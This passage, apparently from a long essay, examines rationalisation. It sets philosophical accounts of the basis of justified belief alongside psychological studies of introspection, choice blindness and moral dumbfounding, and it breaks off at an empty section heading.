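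Demircioğlu (2023), in *Reasons, rationalization, and rationality*, rejects the causal account. On this view, the reason for which someone holds a belief is a premise in their rationalisation of it, meaning an argument for the belief that they endorse. The term implies no criticism. The person must endorse the argument sincerely, and must already accept it or be able to give it without working it out. Suppose that John expects a promotion and would argue for this from his dedication to the company, but his expectation is actually caused, perhaps unknown to him, by his belief that the boss enjoys playing golf with him. On Demircioğlu's view, his dedication is still the reason for which he believes he will be promoted. Demircioğlu adds that if someone with a good argument for a belief discovered that a desire had caused it, they could say "That's interesting!" and go on believing as rationally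 as before.

On this account, Marta's belief is also rational. Requiring that the argument come without deliberation excludes people who have to search for one when challenged, but only until they find it. That seems too lenient. Marta should keep her belief when she learns about her dislike, because the evidence supports it. But this shows only that she has propositional justification, which nobody denied. It doesn't show that she was believing well beforehand, when she would have kept the belief however the evidence changed.

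### The lawyer and the tarot cards

The best-known case against the causal account is Keith Lehrer's, from 1971. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone, including the lawyer, believes he also committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot cards, and when they indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth murder, he believes them. He then re-examines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that proves the client's innocence, and he recognises that it does. But he and everyone else want so badly for the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the proof alone could never have convinced him. Only his faith in the cards can overcome this desire.

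Lehrer thought that the proof could nevertheless give the lawyer knowledge. If so, a belief can be based on a reason that neither caused it nor sustains it. Alvin Goldman replied that as long as he clearly imagined the lawyer believing solely because of the cards, it seemed wrong to call the belief justified.

Marshall Swain tried to satisfy both sides by also counting reasons that would have caused the belief. Suppose that the lawyer had not consulted the cards but still had both the proof and the belief in his client's innocence. The desire could not then have been strong enough to block the belief, so the proof would have caused it. Joseph Tolliver objected with the case of a student who measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period. If she had not measured it but still had both beliefs, her belief about the period would have supported her belief about the length. On Swain's account,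 her belief about the length would therefore be based on her belief about the period, when she actually inferred the period from the length.

Lehrer's case is hard to judge because it is easy to assume that if the lawyer has a proof of his client's innocence, he knows it. The case becomes easier to judge if he consults the cards again and they now indicate guilt. He would go back to believing that his client was guilty, even though he still had the proof and could follow every step. That counts heavily in favour of Goldman's view.

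### Control without causation, and basing without justification

Schönherr thinks that the lawyer will never persuade causal theorists, because the lawyer is lucky in how the cards fell and irrational to trust them. A better challenge needs someone without these faults. Judy, another juror, decides that the defendant is guilty as soon as she sees his strange moustache. She then hears decisive evidence against him and acquires two dispositions. She would revise her belief if she learned that the supposed murder weapon was a toy, and she would keep it if he shaved off the moustache but the evidence stood. So far neither thing has happened, and the moustache still sustains the belief. Schönherr compares the evidence to a thermostat installed in mild weather, which controls the temperature of the office although it has not yet had to switch on the heating.

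Schönherr argues that Judy's belief is justified because the evidence controls it, and that the belief would gain nothing if the evidence also began to cause it. If that is right, either a justified belief need not be based on its reasons or basing need not be causal. The argument is weakest on the toy weapon, because if news about the weapon would end Judy's belief, the moustache does not seem to be enough on its own, and the evidence may already be helping to sustain the belief. Evans himself was willing to accept that the dispositions he appeals to might turn out to be causes. Either way, Judy and Marta reached their verdicts equally foolishly, but Judy is now much better placed because of how she would respond from here on.

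In 2025 Demircioğlu raised the opposite objection to the standard view, arguing that a belief can rest on a good reason and still be unjustified. Thomas expects rain tomorrow because a reliable forecast says so. Asked about the weather in a week and in a month, he predicts rain each time because the forecast says it will rain tomorrow. Demircioğlu concludes that even his belief about tomorrow is unjustified. Michael uses his reason too narrowly. He infers from his coming promotion that he will have $100,000 in the bank in three years. He also believes he will be able to afford a $100,000 car by then, but he does not base this on the promotion, although it supports the belief just as clearly. In both cases, Demircioğlu argues, whether the belief is justified depends partly on what the person does with the same reason elsewhere.

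One reply is that Thomas isn't responding to the support that the forecast gives, and that his other predictions are merely evidence of this. Demircioğlu doubts that a relation of support can cause anything, and notes that Thomas may believe that the forecast supports his prediction for tomorrow and may base the prediction on the forecast because of that belief. The reply seems stronger than this suggests, since people can be good or bad at telling which reasons support what, and this ability can affect what they believe. On either view, the cases suggest that a useful way to examine a suspected rationaliser is to check whether they would accept the same reason in other cases. Dana excused keeping the seller's $20 on the ground that almost everyone does, but would not have accepted this excuse from another customer.

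### The argument against the rationaliser's belief

If justified belief needs the right basis, there is a short argument that rationalisers' beliefs are unjustified:

1. The reasons that a rationaliser offers do not sustain the belief.
2. A belief is justified only if it is based on adequate reasons.
3. So the rationaliser's belief is unjustified, even if it is true and the reasons offered support it well.

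The argument also assumes that no other adequate reason sustains the belief. This is usually a fair assumption about rationalisers, because a distorting factor is by definition not evidence.

Marta's offered reasons do not sustain her belief, but this isn't part of the definition of rationalisation, which concerns a biased search. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) describe how a desire to defend a conclusion could bias someone's memories, starting points and sense of what is plausible so thoroughly that the desire, rather than the stated reasons, best explains the belief. They offer this as a hypothesis about moral and philosophical thinking, and it need not be true of every rationaliser. Cushman holds that people often adopt the reasons they have made up, and an adopted reason may start to sustain the belief. Dana might have called the seller back if she had found no excuse, so her excuses may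 be part of why she didn't.

Leite would object on different grounds. If a person can settle what their belief is based on by sincerely offering reasons for it, there may be no earlier fact about its basis for those reasons to misrepresent. Evans points out that every belief depends on many psychological and environmental conditions that are not its basis, so finding dislike among a belief's causes doesn't show that the belief is based on dislike.

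The argument can survive with a weaker claim, that the reasons would not sustain the belief at its present strength without the distorting factor. Schwitzgebel and Ellis say that rationalisation typically produces more confidence than the evidence warrants. If someone's reasons justify being fairly sure, and a wish makes them certain, they may be justified in believing the claim but not in being certain of it. This conclusion is more modest than the original, but it fits more cases.

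It is widely accepted that a justified belief must rest on adequate reasons, and recent work such as McAllister's *Phenomenal Explanationism and Doxastic Justification* (2026) still relies on this requirement. Paul Silva has drawn attention to an argument against the requirement, without endorsing the argument. Someone who rescues a child in order to harm it years later acts from an appalling motive, but the rescue is morally permissible. If a permissible action needs no good motive, it isn't obvious why a permissible belief should need a good basis. Luis Oliveira answers that we choose our actions but not our beliefs, and that calling a belief justified compares it with an ideal, plausibly that of believing the right thing for the right reason. Philosophers who think that people are responsible for their beliefs in some broader way may find this less persuasive.

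Patrick Bondy and Duncan Pritchard defend the requirement by appealing to luck. Helen believes that there is ice cream in her freezer because she irrationally fears running out, and her trustworthy roommate has also told her that there is some. She is lucky to have the roommate's word, because she would have believed the same thing without it. Schönherr replies that this luck would remain even if the roommate's word helped to sustain her belief, since her fear would still have produced the belief if the roommate had said nothing.

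Silva and Oliveira report a further worry that the basing requirement may make far too many beliefs unjustified. Hilary Kornblith argues that people don't generalise according to the rules of probability, so hardly anyone would have justified generalisations if these had to rest on the reasons philosophers usually have in mind. He prefers Goldman's approach, on which a belief is justified when it was produced by a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. Marta's belief is unjustified on this approach too, because disliking someone's smirk is not a reliable way of identifying murderers. The verdict that beliefs are unjustified in clear cases of rationalisation is therefore more secure than the basing requirement that people usually cite for it.

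This judgment concerns how Marta believes and doesn't weaken the evidence. An undecided juror who heard her list the fingerprints, the threat and the eyewitnesses could form a justified belief from that list. Marta doesn't need to change her mind, but the basis of her belief has to change.

### When the basis shifts

A belief can stay the same while its basis changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who infers that Pablo Neruda was a great poet from the premises that all great poets are revolutionaries and that Neruda was a revolutionary. Later they see that this inference is invalid, but by then they believe that every winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature is a great poet and that Neruda won it, so they continue to believe he was a great poet for a different reason. Ye's account seems to allow such shifts, because a reason can presumably become the basis of a belief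 by sustaining it, even if something else produced it.

So Marta's belief could become justified by the second week of the trial, but this is harder for her than for the reader of Neruda, who could drop the old reason on seeing that it was a bad one. Marta never regarded her dislike as a reason, so she has nothing to reject, and recognising that the fingerprints are good evidence does not by itself weaken the dislike's influence on her belief.

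How Marta would respond if circumstances changed is a better sign that the shift had happened than her fluency in citing the evidence or her own word. She could cite the evidence fluently in the first week, and people can be mistaken about why they believe things. The dispositions to look for are the two that Schönherr gives Judy. Suppose the laboratory withdrew the fingerprint report and the eyewitnesses retracted. If Marta then gave up her belief, dislike alone could no longer be sustaining it. Suppose instead that the evidence stood, but she learned that the smirk was caused by a facial palsy and her dislike turned to sympathy. If she stayed as sure as before, the evidence would be enough by itself to sustain her belief.

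Both results together would be strong evidence of a complete shift. If she stayed sure in both situations, her belief would have two supports, each sufficient on its own. Evans could then say that her belief rests partly on the evidence, though Bondy and Pritchard could still object that she would have believed the same thing without it.

Smaller changes are informative too. If one of several eyewitnesses withdrew, someone relying on the evidence should become slightly less sure, whereas someone relying on dislike would probably stay just as sure. Marta's response to equally strong evidence against a defendant she liked would be another sign. If fingerprints and eyewitnesses convinced her only about people who smirk, it would be hard to maintain that they were what convinced her here.

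Even when a belief comes to rest entirely on the reasons, a problem may remain if the person gathered them while still biased. Marta is fairly safe from this, because the court made her listen to both the prosecution and the defence. Mitchell stopped at the first commentary that condemned Kant. Even if he loses his dislike of the prose and comes to base his belief entirely on the commentary's arguments, he may still be too confident, because he never read a commentary on the other side.

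## Whether people know why they decided

Marta told another juror that the fingerprints and the eyewitnesses had convinced her. She believed this, but her dislike of the defendant had settled the matter days earlier. If people can usually tell what made them decide, her mistake is unusual, and the easiest way to find out whether someone is rationalising is to ask them. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over how common such mistakes are. Early experiments made them look almost universal. Some recent ones suggest that people know much more about their own decisions than that, though perhaps not whether a dislike like Marta's has settled the matter.

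### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known experiment grew out of an attempt to find out whether the smell of clothes affects what shoppers think of them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports that smell didn't seem to matter, but position did. In one study, run in a shop as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

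The interviewers then asked the shoppers why they had chosen that pair, and nobody mentioned its position. When asked directly whether position might have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misheard the question or that the interviewer was mad. Nisbett and Wilson weren't sure why position mattered, but guessed that shoppers habitually look around before choosing, and so pass over what they see first.

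From this and many other experiments, they concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes". By this they meant that people may have little or no ability to find out, by looking inward, how they judge, choose and solve problems, as opposed to how they see or remember. They claimed that people often can't say accurately how a particular thing affected their judgement. When people try, they may be judging how plausible such an effect is, using theories about behaviour that they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting a memory of what went on in their minds. Some of the resulting reports are true, but only because the shared theory happens to fit the case.

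On this view, a shopper who says she preferred the right-hand pair of stockings for its sheerness is answering the question of why people like stockings. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because of the people there may have asked themselves why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people they most dislike weren't there.

Nisbett and Wilson granted that people know their sensations, their plans and what they are paying attention to, and know their emotions much better than observers do. They called this knowledge of content, and held that people mistake it for knowledge of process. One acquaintance said he knew exactly how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this didn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

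Their other experiments found that people overlooked some influences on their responses and reported others that had no detectable effect. In one, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered questions such as naming a detergent. Memorising the relevant pairs doubled the frequency of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Asked why they had thought of Tide, students said that it was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it or that they liked the box. In another experiment, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said that it had made the passage more moving.

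Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most direct test of the idea that people rely on shared theories. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, and then said how each detail had affected each rating. The researchers could estimate each detail's real effect by comparing readers who were given it with readers who weren't. Another group saw no file and guessed how such details would affect them.

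The readers' reports on intelligence matched the real effects almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation). But people who had seen no file did just as well, at 0.98, because everybody knows that good grades are supposed to suggest intelligence. The readers' reports on the other three ratings matched the real effects poorly, with correlations of −0.31 for likeability, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and again they closely resembled the guesses. Nisbett and Wilson drew from this the strict rule that a correct report shows that someone is aware of what influenced them only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

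The experiments have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A factor can also change how often people choose an item without being the main reason any of them chose it. About a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair even if position had made no difference, so nobody can say which of those who picked it were influenced by its position. The correlations in the job experiment compare group averages for only five details, and critics who reanalysed the data with other statistical tests found clear evidence that the readers did know something about their own judgements.

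### Observing oneself

In his self-perception theory, the psychologist Daryl Bem had already proposed that people often learn what they think much as an observer would. Asked whether he likes brown bread, a man may reason that he must, since he is always eating it. Bem thought that people depend on such inferences mainly when their inner feelings are weak or unclear. In an experiment by Bem and Keith McConnell, people wrote essays against their own views, believing that they had a free choice. Their opinions moved towards what they had written, but they were unaware of the change. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said that they had thought the same all along.

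Surgeons treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves that connects the two halves of the brain. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one of these split-brain patients a chicken's claw that only the left half of his brain could see and, at the same time, a snowy scene that only the right half could see. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand, which the left half controls, and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he answered using the left half, which had not seen the snow. He said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

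This is confabulation, and the experimenters knew the real cause of the choice because they had arranged it. The case shows how quickly a person can produce a fluent explanation without access to the true one. We can learn little from it about how often people whose brains still have that connection lack such access.

### The wrong photograph

Researchers at Lund University in Sweden found a way to study invented explanations in individual healthy people, which they called choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) complained that nobody was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, although their article was perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies. They offered choice blindness as a remedy.

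*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports the original experiment. In it, 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had just rejected, which was on a second card hidden behind the chosen one.

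Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Even with unlimited time to look and faces that weren't much alike, they noticed no more than 27% at once. Including swaps they mentioned in an interview afterwards, they noticed at most 26% overall. In most of the remaining cases, they explained a choice they had not made. Some explanations mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which can't have been the reasons for the original choice. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde said they had chosen the woman for her dark hair. Other explanations clearly came from the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photo looked solemn.

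Johansson and colleagues had raters compare these explanations with ones people gave for choices that had not been swapped, and found no difference in length, emotion, detail or certainty. They suggested that, on a radical reading, this casts doubt on ordinary explanations too, so that invention might be the norm and truthful reporting might need proof. But the comparison can't support that much. An accurate witness and a sincerely mistaken one may speak at the same length and with the same confidence, which is no reason to doubt the accurate one. If participants really didn't notice the swap, the experiment shows that people can sincerely give false reasons.

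### Noticing and saying nothing

That proviso is now in dispute. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had confirmed that the effect was real, and that participants hadn't just been afraid to say that something odd was going on. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether people notice the switch without saying so. They replaced the card trick with a computer task. In one experiment, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of colour photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had been rated more beautiful in a competition. Eight times, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. They had five seconds to look at it before answering, while an eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

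Afterwards the researchers told the participants about the swaps, gave them a sheet showing every pair in a new order, and asked which ones the computer had swapped. Participants had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time, but they picked out 84% of them on the sheet, and they seldom picked a pair that hadn't been swapped. Only 7% of the swaps went undetected both times. At the first swap, 10 of the 41 participants objected, but 31 later picked it out.

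Ten participants never objected. They identified about as many swaps on the sheet as everyone else, and nine of them said they had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for the photographs on the screen. One participant was visibly startled by the first two swaps, said "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained why they had chosen it. These people were going along with what they thought the experimenter wanted, and gave reasons for pictures they knew they had not chosen. Their answers therefore fail the sincerity condition for rationalisation. They were not confabulating either, though an experimenter who had only a recording of the reasons might easily think they were.

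A second experiment, with 23 people and black-and-white photographs of women's faces, gave less clear results. Participants objected to 60% of the swaps on the spot but picked out only 43% afterwards, and about a quarter of the swaps went unreported both times. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, and participants had evidently forgotten many of the swaps they noticed, since they later picked out only about half of those they had objected to aloud. The swaps that were never reported are the best candidates for real choice blindness in these experiments.

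Participants' pupils were wider after a swap than after an honest display, whether or not they said anything about it, and in the face experiment this was true even of swaps they never reported. Grassi and colleagues take this as evidence that people noticed and kept quiet. Another team had found a similar widening in 2023 and attributed it to extra mental effort by people unaware of the swap. Pupil size alone can't show which explanation is right, since the brain might register a mismatch without the person becoming aware of it. The answers on the sheet are better evidence, although Grassi and colleagues concede that these answers could partly reflect guesswork afterwards. A participant who had just learned about the swaps might see a pair again, realise which photograph they preferred, remember explaining the other one, and work out that the photographs had been swapped.

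The results for colour photographs show fairly convincingly that a participant's silence is a poor sign that they missed the swap, but not that everyone in Johansson's experiment noticed it. On a computer, a participant may suspect a fault or think they pressed the wrong key. When an experimenter slides a card across the table, there seems to be no room for error, so a person who remembers choosing the blonde may decide that their memory is wrong. Grassi and colleagues expect silent noticing in both settings, but for different reasons.

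What people think of the experimenter also matters. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, had 77 students choose between faces and then click on a reason for each choice, such as the eyes or the mouth. One button read "I chose the other card". The program made three swaps. Between the first and the second, most of the students saw a fake Windows error message and went to ask for help. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. A control group saw no error.

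At the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the bungling researcher clicked the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of the control group. The three groups had hardly differed before the error message, and by the last swap they no longer differed significantly. It is hard to tell whether meeting the bungler made students look more carefully or only made them readier to object. Someone who accepts the wrong face may be making a sensible inference, because they have only a faint memory of a quick choice between two strangers and good reason to believe that laboratories don't usually swap the pictures. If the laboratory seems unreliable, it makes sense to trust the memory more.

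### Reporting what one weighed

Someone who chooses a face after looking at it for a few seconds has little to know about why they chose it. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied decisions in which people weigh several considerations. In three of their studies, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table described every option on nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby, or a film's plot and dialogue. Participants then reported how much they had cared about each attribute and how they had combined them.

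Researchers can't observe these weights directly, but they can estimate them from a hundred choices. If someone keeps choosing the larger home even when it has a worse kitchen and more traffic, size must matter a lot to them. Morris and colleagues fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to find the weights that best explained them. They also allowed for shortcuts, because many people don't add up every attribute. Some decide by a single attribute, some treat every attribute they care about as equally important, and some consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants used none of these shortcuts. Earlier studies assumed that everyone weighed every attribute in full, which may have made people look worse at reporting how they chose than they were.

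The average correlation between the weights a participant reported and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second, and 0.57 in the study of films. Around half of the participants choosing homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it, but excluding participants who used a single attribute still left averages of 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less good at reporting their shortcuts, with between 35% and 47% getting all of them right, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

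These reports might still have come from general knowledge about what people want in a home, or from participants remembering their choices and drawing conclusions from them, as Bem described. Morris and colleagues therefore showed other people a participant's choices, asked them to work out the weights and shortcuts behind them, and paid them for accuracy. In this test, which Nisbett and Wilson had proposed, the observers did worse than the participants, by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, although the participants were not paid for accuracy.

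Psychologists had not expected this. Before revealing the results, Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. They predicted 0.44. Only three of them said 0.80, nobody went higher, and senior academics were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. (On the shortcuts, the experts' average prediction was almost exactly right.)

However, the conditions favoured self-knowledge. Participants were told at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that they would have to report it. The tables labelled every attribute, so participants already had words for everything they might have been weighing, and a hundred similar choices gave them time to settle on a rule. Above all, nobody tried to influence the choices covertly. Morris and colleagues didn't, for example, keep putting one home on the right and then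 ask whether its position had mattered. They also acknowledge that choosers may have been more accurate than observers because they drew on private memories or theories about themselves. They think this unlikely to explain the whole difference, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect in some people to worse than chance in others. Questionnaires about how reflective people were and how well they understood themselves didn't predict how accurate they would be.

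### What one weighed and what made one weigh it

The shoppers and the home-hunters were answering different questions. A home-hunter who says size mattered most is reporting what she considered and how much she cared about it. A shopper who denies that position mattered is making a claim about a cause she never considered. People could be good at reporting what they considered and very bad at identifying other causes, which would make the two sets of results consistent.

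*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, makes a similar distinction about the stocking case. It argues that sceptics are wrong to test introspection by asking whether people can identify the psychological causes of a decision process, such as the position of the stockings, because introspection would only tell them about the process itself. It also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and retrospection for introspection. If a shopper tries to reconstruct her choice some time later and gets it wrong, the error may lie in her reconstruction, and introspection while she was choosing might have been more accurate.

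This seems right as a defence of introspection. The shopper may well have examined the knit of each pair, and the position effect doesn't contradict her if she says she did. Nisbett and Wilson had allowed that people know what they were attending to, so the disagreement is partly about whether to call that knowledge access to the process. But the defence doesn't make her answer correct. She was asked why she chose the right-hand pair, and its sheerness can't explain why she preferred it to three others that were just as sheer. "Why did you decide that?" is usually a question about causes, and people who answer by listing what they considered can do so accurately and still be wrong about what caused the decision.

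In rationalisation, the causes that people never considered matter most. Dana could accurately report what went through her mind when she kept the $20, but she couldn't so easily see that her wish for the money made her excuses seem good enough. If asked to rate how much weight she gave each excuse, she might have done as well as the home-hunters.

A hidden influence can also change the weights themselves. Suppose an estate agent mentions a noisy road just before showing a client two homes, and the client then cares more about traffic than she otherwise would have. She could correctly report that traffic decided her choice without knowing that the agent's remark was why it mattered so much. Subtle visual cues can change how people choose between options with several attributes, so Morris and colleagues suggest introducing such cues and testing whether people can report how their way of choosing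 has changed. If they could, it would be much harder to maintain that people know only what they weighed.

The shoppers' mistake doesn't by itself amount to rationalisation. A pair's position is no evidence of its quality, so it can be a distorting factor, but the experiment doesn't show that it biased a search for reasons. A shopper may have picked the last pair and afterwards given the first sensible reason that occurred to her. It would take a different kind of experiment to show whether people generally reach their judgements before they reason about them.

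### Looking inward for bias

People are readier to believe that hidden influences affect others than that they affect themselves. In 2002 the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the bias blind spot. They described common biases to people, who rated themselves as less subject to them than the average American. Pronin's explanation is that people judge others by what they do and themselves by looking inward, where they find no sign of bias.

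Nisbett and Wilson had come across the same pattern decades earlier. In a study by Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, participants took a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill, which they believed would give them palpitations and trembling hands. These participants tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for symptoms that the shocks had caused. Only 3 of the 12 the researchers interviewed said they had thought anything like this. When the researchers explained the theory, participants typically said that it was very interesting and that many people probably did react that way, but that they hadn't.

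Looking inward and finding no bias is weak evidence that there is none, because a biased person would usually find none either. If Dana examines her thinking, she finds several considerations that seem fair to her, but so would someone who had weighed the matter honestly. Suppose that when people search their minds for bias, 95 of every 100 unbiased people find none, and so do 90 of every 100 biased people. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be biased or unbiased, then searched and found nothing, should raise the probability that they are unbiased from 50% to only about 51%. These figures are invented, but finding nothing would be much stronger evidence only if biased people often noticed their own bias.

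Everyday experience rarely corrects people's impression that they know what causes their behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson describe an insomniac who blames his sleeplessness on stress. He can always find some stress to blame, and if he sleeps well in his most stressful week, he can say that the stress exhausted him.

Admitting to an influence isn't reliable evidence of it either. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students rated a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. Most of them (55%) said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but a comparison with students who heard no saw showed no detectable effect on any of the ratings. An individual can seldom make such a comparison for a single decision, but someone who makes many similar decisions sometimes can. A teacher who is sure she marks without favouritism could cover the names on half of the essays and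 see whether her favourites' marks fall.

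## Whether reasoning produces judgements or defends them

A shopper who praised the sheerness of the right-hand stockings may have compared all four pairs before she chose, or she may have first thought about sheerness when the interviewer asked. Her answer would sound the same either way, so researchers can't find out whether reasons come before or after a judgement just by asking. Instead, they have persuaded people to give up their reasons to see whether they also give up the judgement, and they have influenced people's judgements to see whether their reasons change to match. Several of the most famous results have replicated poorly.

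### The story of Mark and Julie

Haidt's 2001 article proposed the social intuitionist model of moral judgement. On this model, hearing about an action sets off an intuition, which produces the judgement almost at once. Conscious reasoning comes later, usually because somebody has asked for a justification or needs persuading. Reasoning can still change judgements, Haidt thought. What one person says may set off a new intuition in another, and on rare occasions people change their own minds by private reflection. Since the model describes what usually happens, a few people who do this don't refute it.

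If Haidt was right, psychologists had misread a good deal of earlier research. Lawrence Kohlberg and others had asked people to give reasons for their verdicts on moral dilemmas, found that the reasons fitted, and assumed that they had led to the verdicts. But the reasons would fit just as well if people had chosen them afterwards to support their verdicts.

In 2000, Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy found evidence that people judge first and look for reasons afterwards. They interviewed 31 students at the University of Virginia about a story in which Julie and Mark, a brother and sister on holiday from college, decide to have sex once. The two use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers had written the story so that nobody came to harm. Most students said straight away that the act was wrong and then began looking for reasons.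 When they mentioned the dangers of inbreeding, the interviewer reminded them of the contraception, and when they said that the pair would suffer emotionally, the interviewer pointed out that in the story they hadn't. Many students ended by saying that they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong, a state that Haidt called moral dumbfounding. The share who said the act was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, an increase of about four students.

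Strictly, a dumbfounded person has failed to rationalise, since they finish without a reason. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis think that someone who offers one excuse after another, and keeps the verdict when they all fail, was probably not relying on any of them. Outside a laboratory, where nobody is refuting the excuses, a brief and biased search would usually find a passable one. Schwitzgebel and Ellis count disgust as the distorting factor, which assumes that finding an act disgusting is poor evidence that it is immoral. People who think that acts are wrong because they are repugnant would disagree.

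### What the students actually believed

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons and that the interviewer had talked them out of mentioning them. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them (20).

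The researchers then repeated the interview with 28 other students. Of these, 21 condemned the act and chose their reasons from a list or added their own. The interviewer told 19 of them that "no harm has occurred or will occur", and none of the 19 changed their verdict. But they dropped most of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, which counts as being dumbfounded by the usual criteria. Yet when the interviewer asked what they could actually believe, all 21 said they could not believe there would be no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of them, and all 17 agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt pressured to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if nobody could be harmed.

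To estimate how common real dumbfounding is, Royzman and colleagues surveyed 53 students over several weeks. Only 14 both accepted that the act was harmless and thought that harmless breaches of a moral norm are acceptable. Four of those 14 had still condemned Julie and Mark. In interviews, one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks, two resolved the conflict once they saw it, and the fourth was the one student out of 53 left dumbfounded.

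The interviews show convincingly that people who fall silent in an argument haven't necessarily run out of reasons. The figure of one in 53 is less convincing, because it depends on excluding everyone who had any reason at all, whether or not that reason led to their verdict. The students gave their verdicts in one survey and, four weeks later, said in another whether they believed the act would do harm. A student who found the act repellent could have judged it wrong and then inferred from this that it must end badly. Royzman and colleagues accept that people often infer harm from wrongness, but reply that such a student still has a reason and so isn't dumbfounded. This answers Haidt's claim about dumbfounding but not his claim that the judgement comes before the reasons, since a belief that resulted from the verdict can't have led to it.

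In *Reasons or rationalizations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection, that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that one's judgement depends on it. Marta endorsed the fingerprint evidence, though her judgement didn't depend on it. A better test would be whether students who object to the risk of emotional damage object as strongly to other lawful love affairs that carry the same risk.

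A reason can also concern what might have happened. A drunk driver who gets home safely has still done wrong, and telling people that nobody was hurt won't change their minds. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, applied this to Julie and Mark, whom they made first cousins so that opinions would vary more. Among 238 people, the judged likelihood of harm correlated with the judged wrongness of the act at 0.64. In a further sample of 205 the figure was 0.61, but disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness, at 0.80. Because these correlations can't show what caused what, the researchers also ran an experiment in which they drew some people's attention to harms that could have occurred, and these people judged such acts more severely. So thinking about possible harm can make a verdict harsher, though this doesn't show that it produced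 the verdict in the first place.

If people worked out their verdicts by conscious reasoning on the spot, a distracting task should disturb the verdicts. In a preregistered study of 1,686 people, *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023), those given such a task offered fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but their judgements did not differ. Haidt and Björklund had described the same pattern in 2008, in a passage quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, from a study they had left out of their original manuscript. Researchers have also found dumbfounding among Chinese and Indian participants and in a mainly Middle Eastern and North African group.

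These results favour Haidt on the timing, since people don't seem to need much conscious reasoning to condemn Julie and Mark. But someone may have thought about incest years ago, or learned a rule against it that other people had good reasons for, and now remember the answer. Their judgement would be an intuition when they made it, but it could still rest on reasons. An interview that starts with the verdict can't show how the verdict was first formed.

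### Reasons that change with the case

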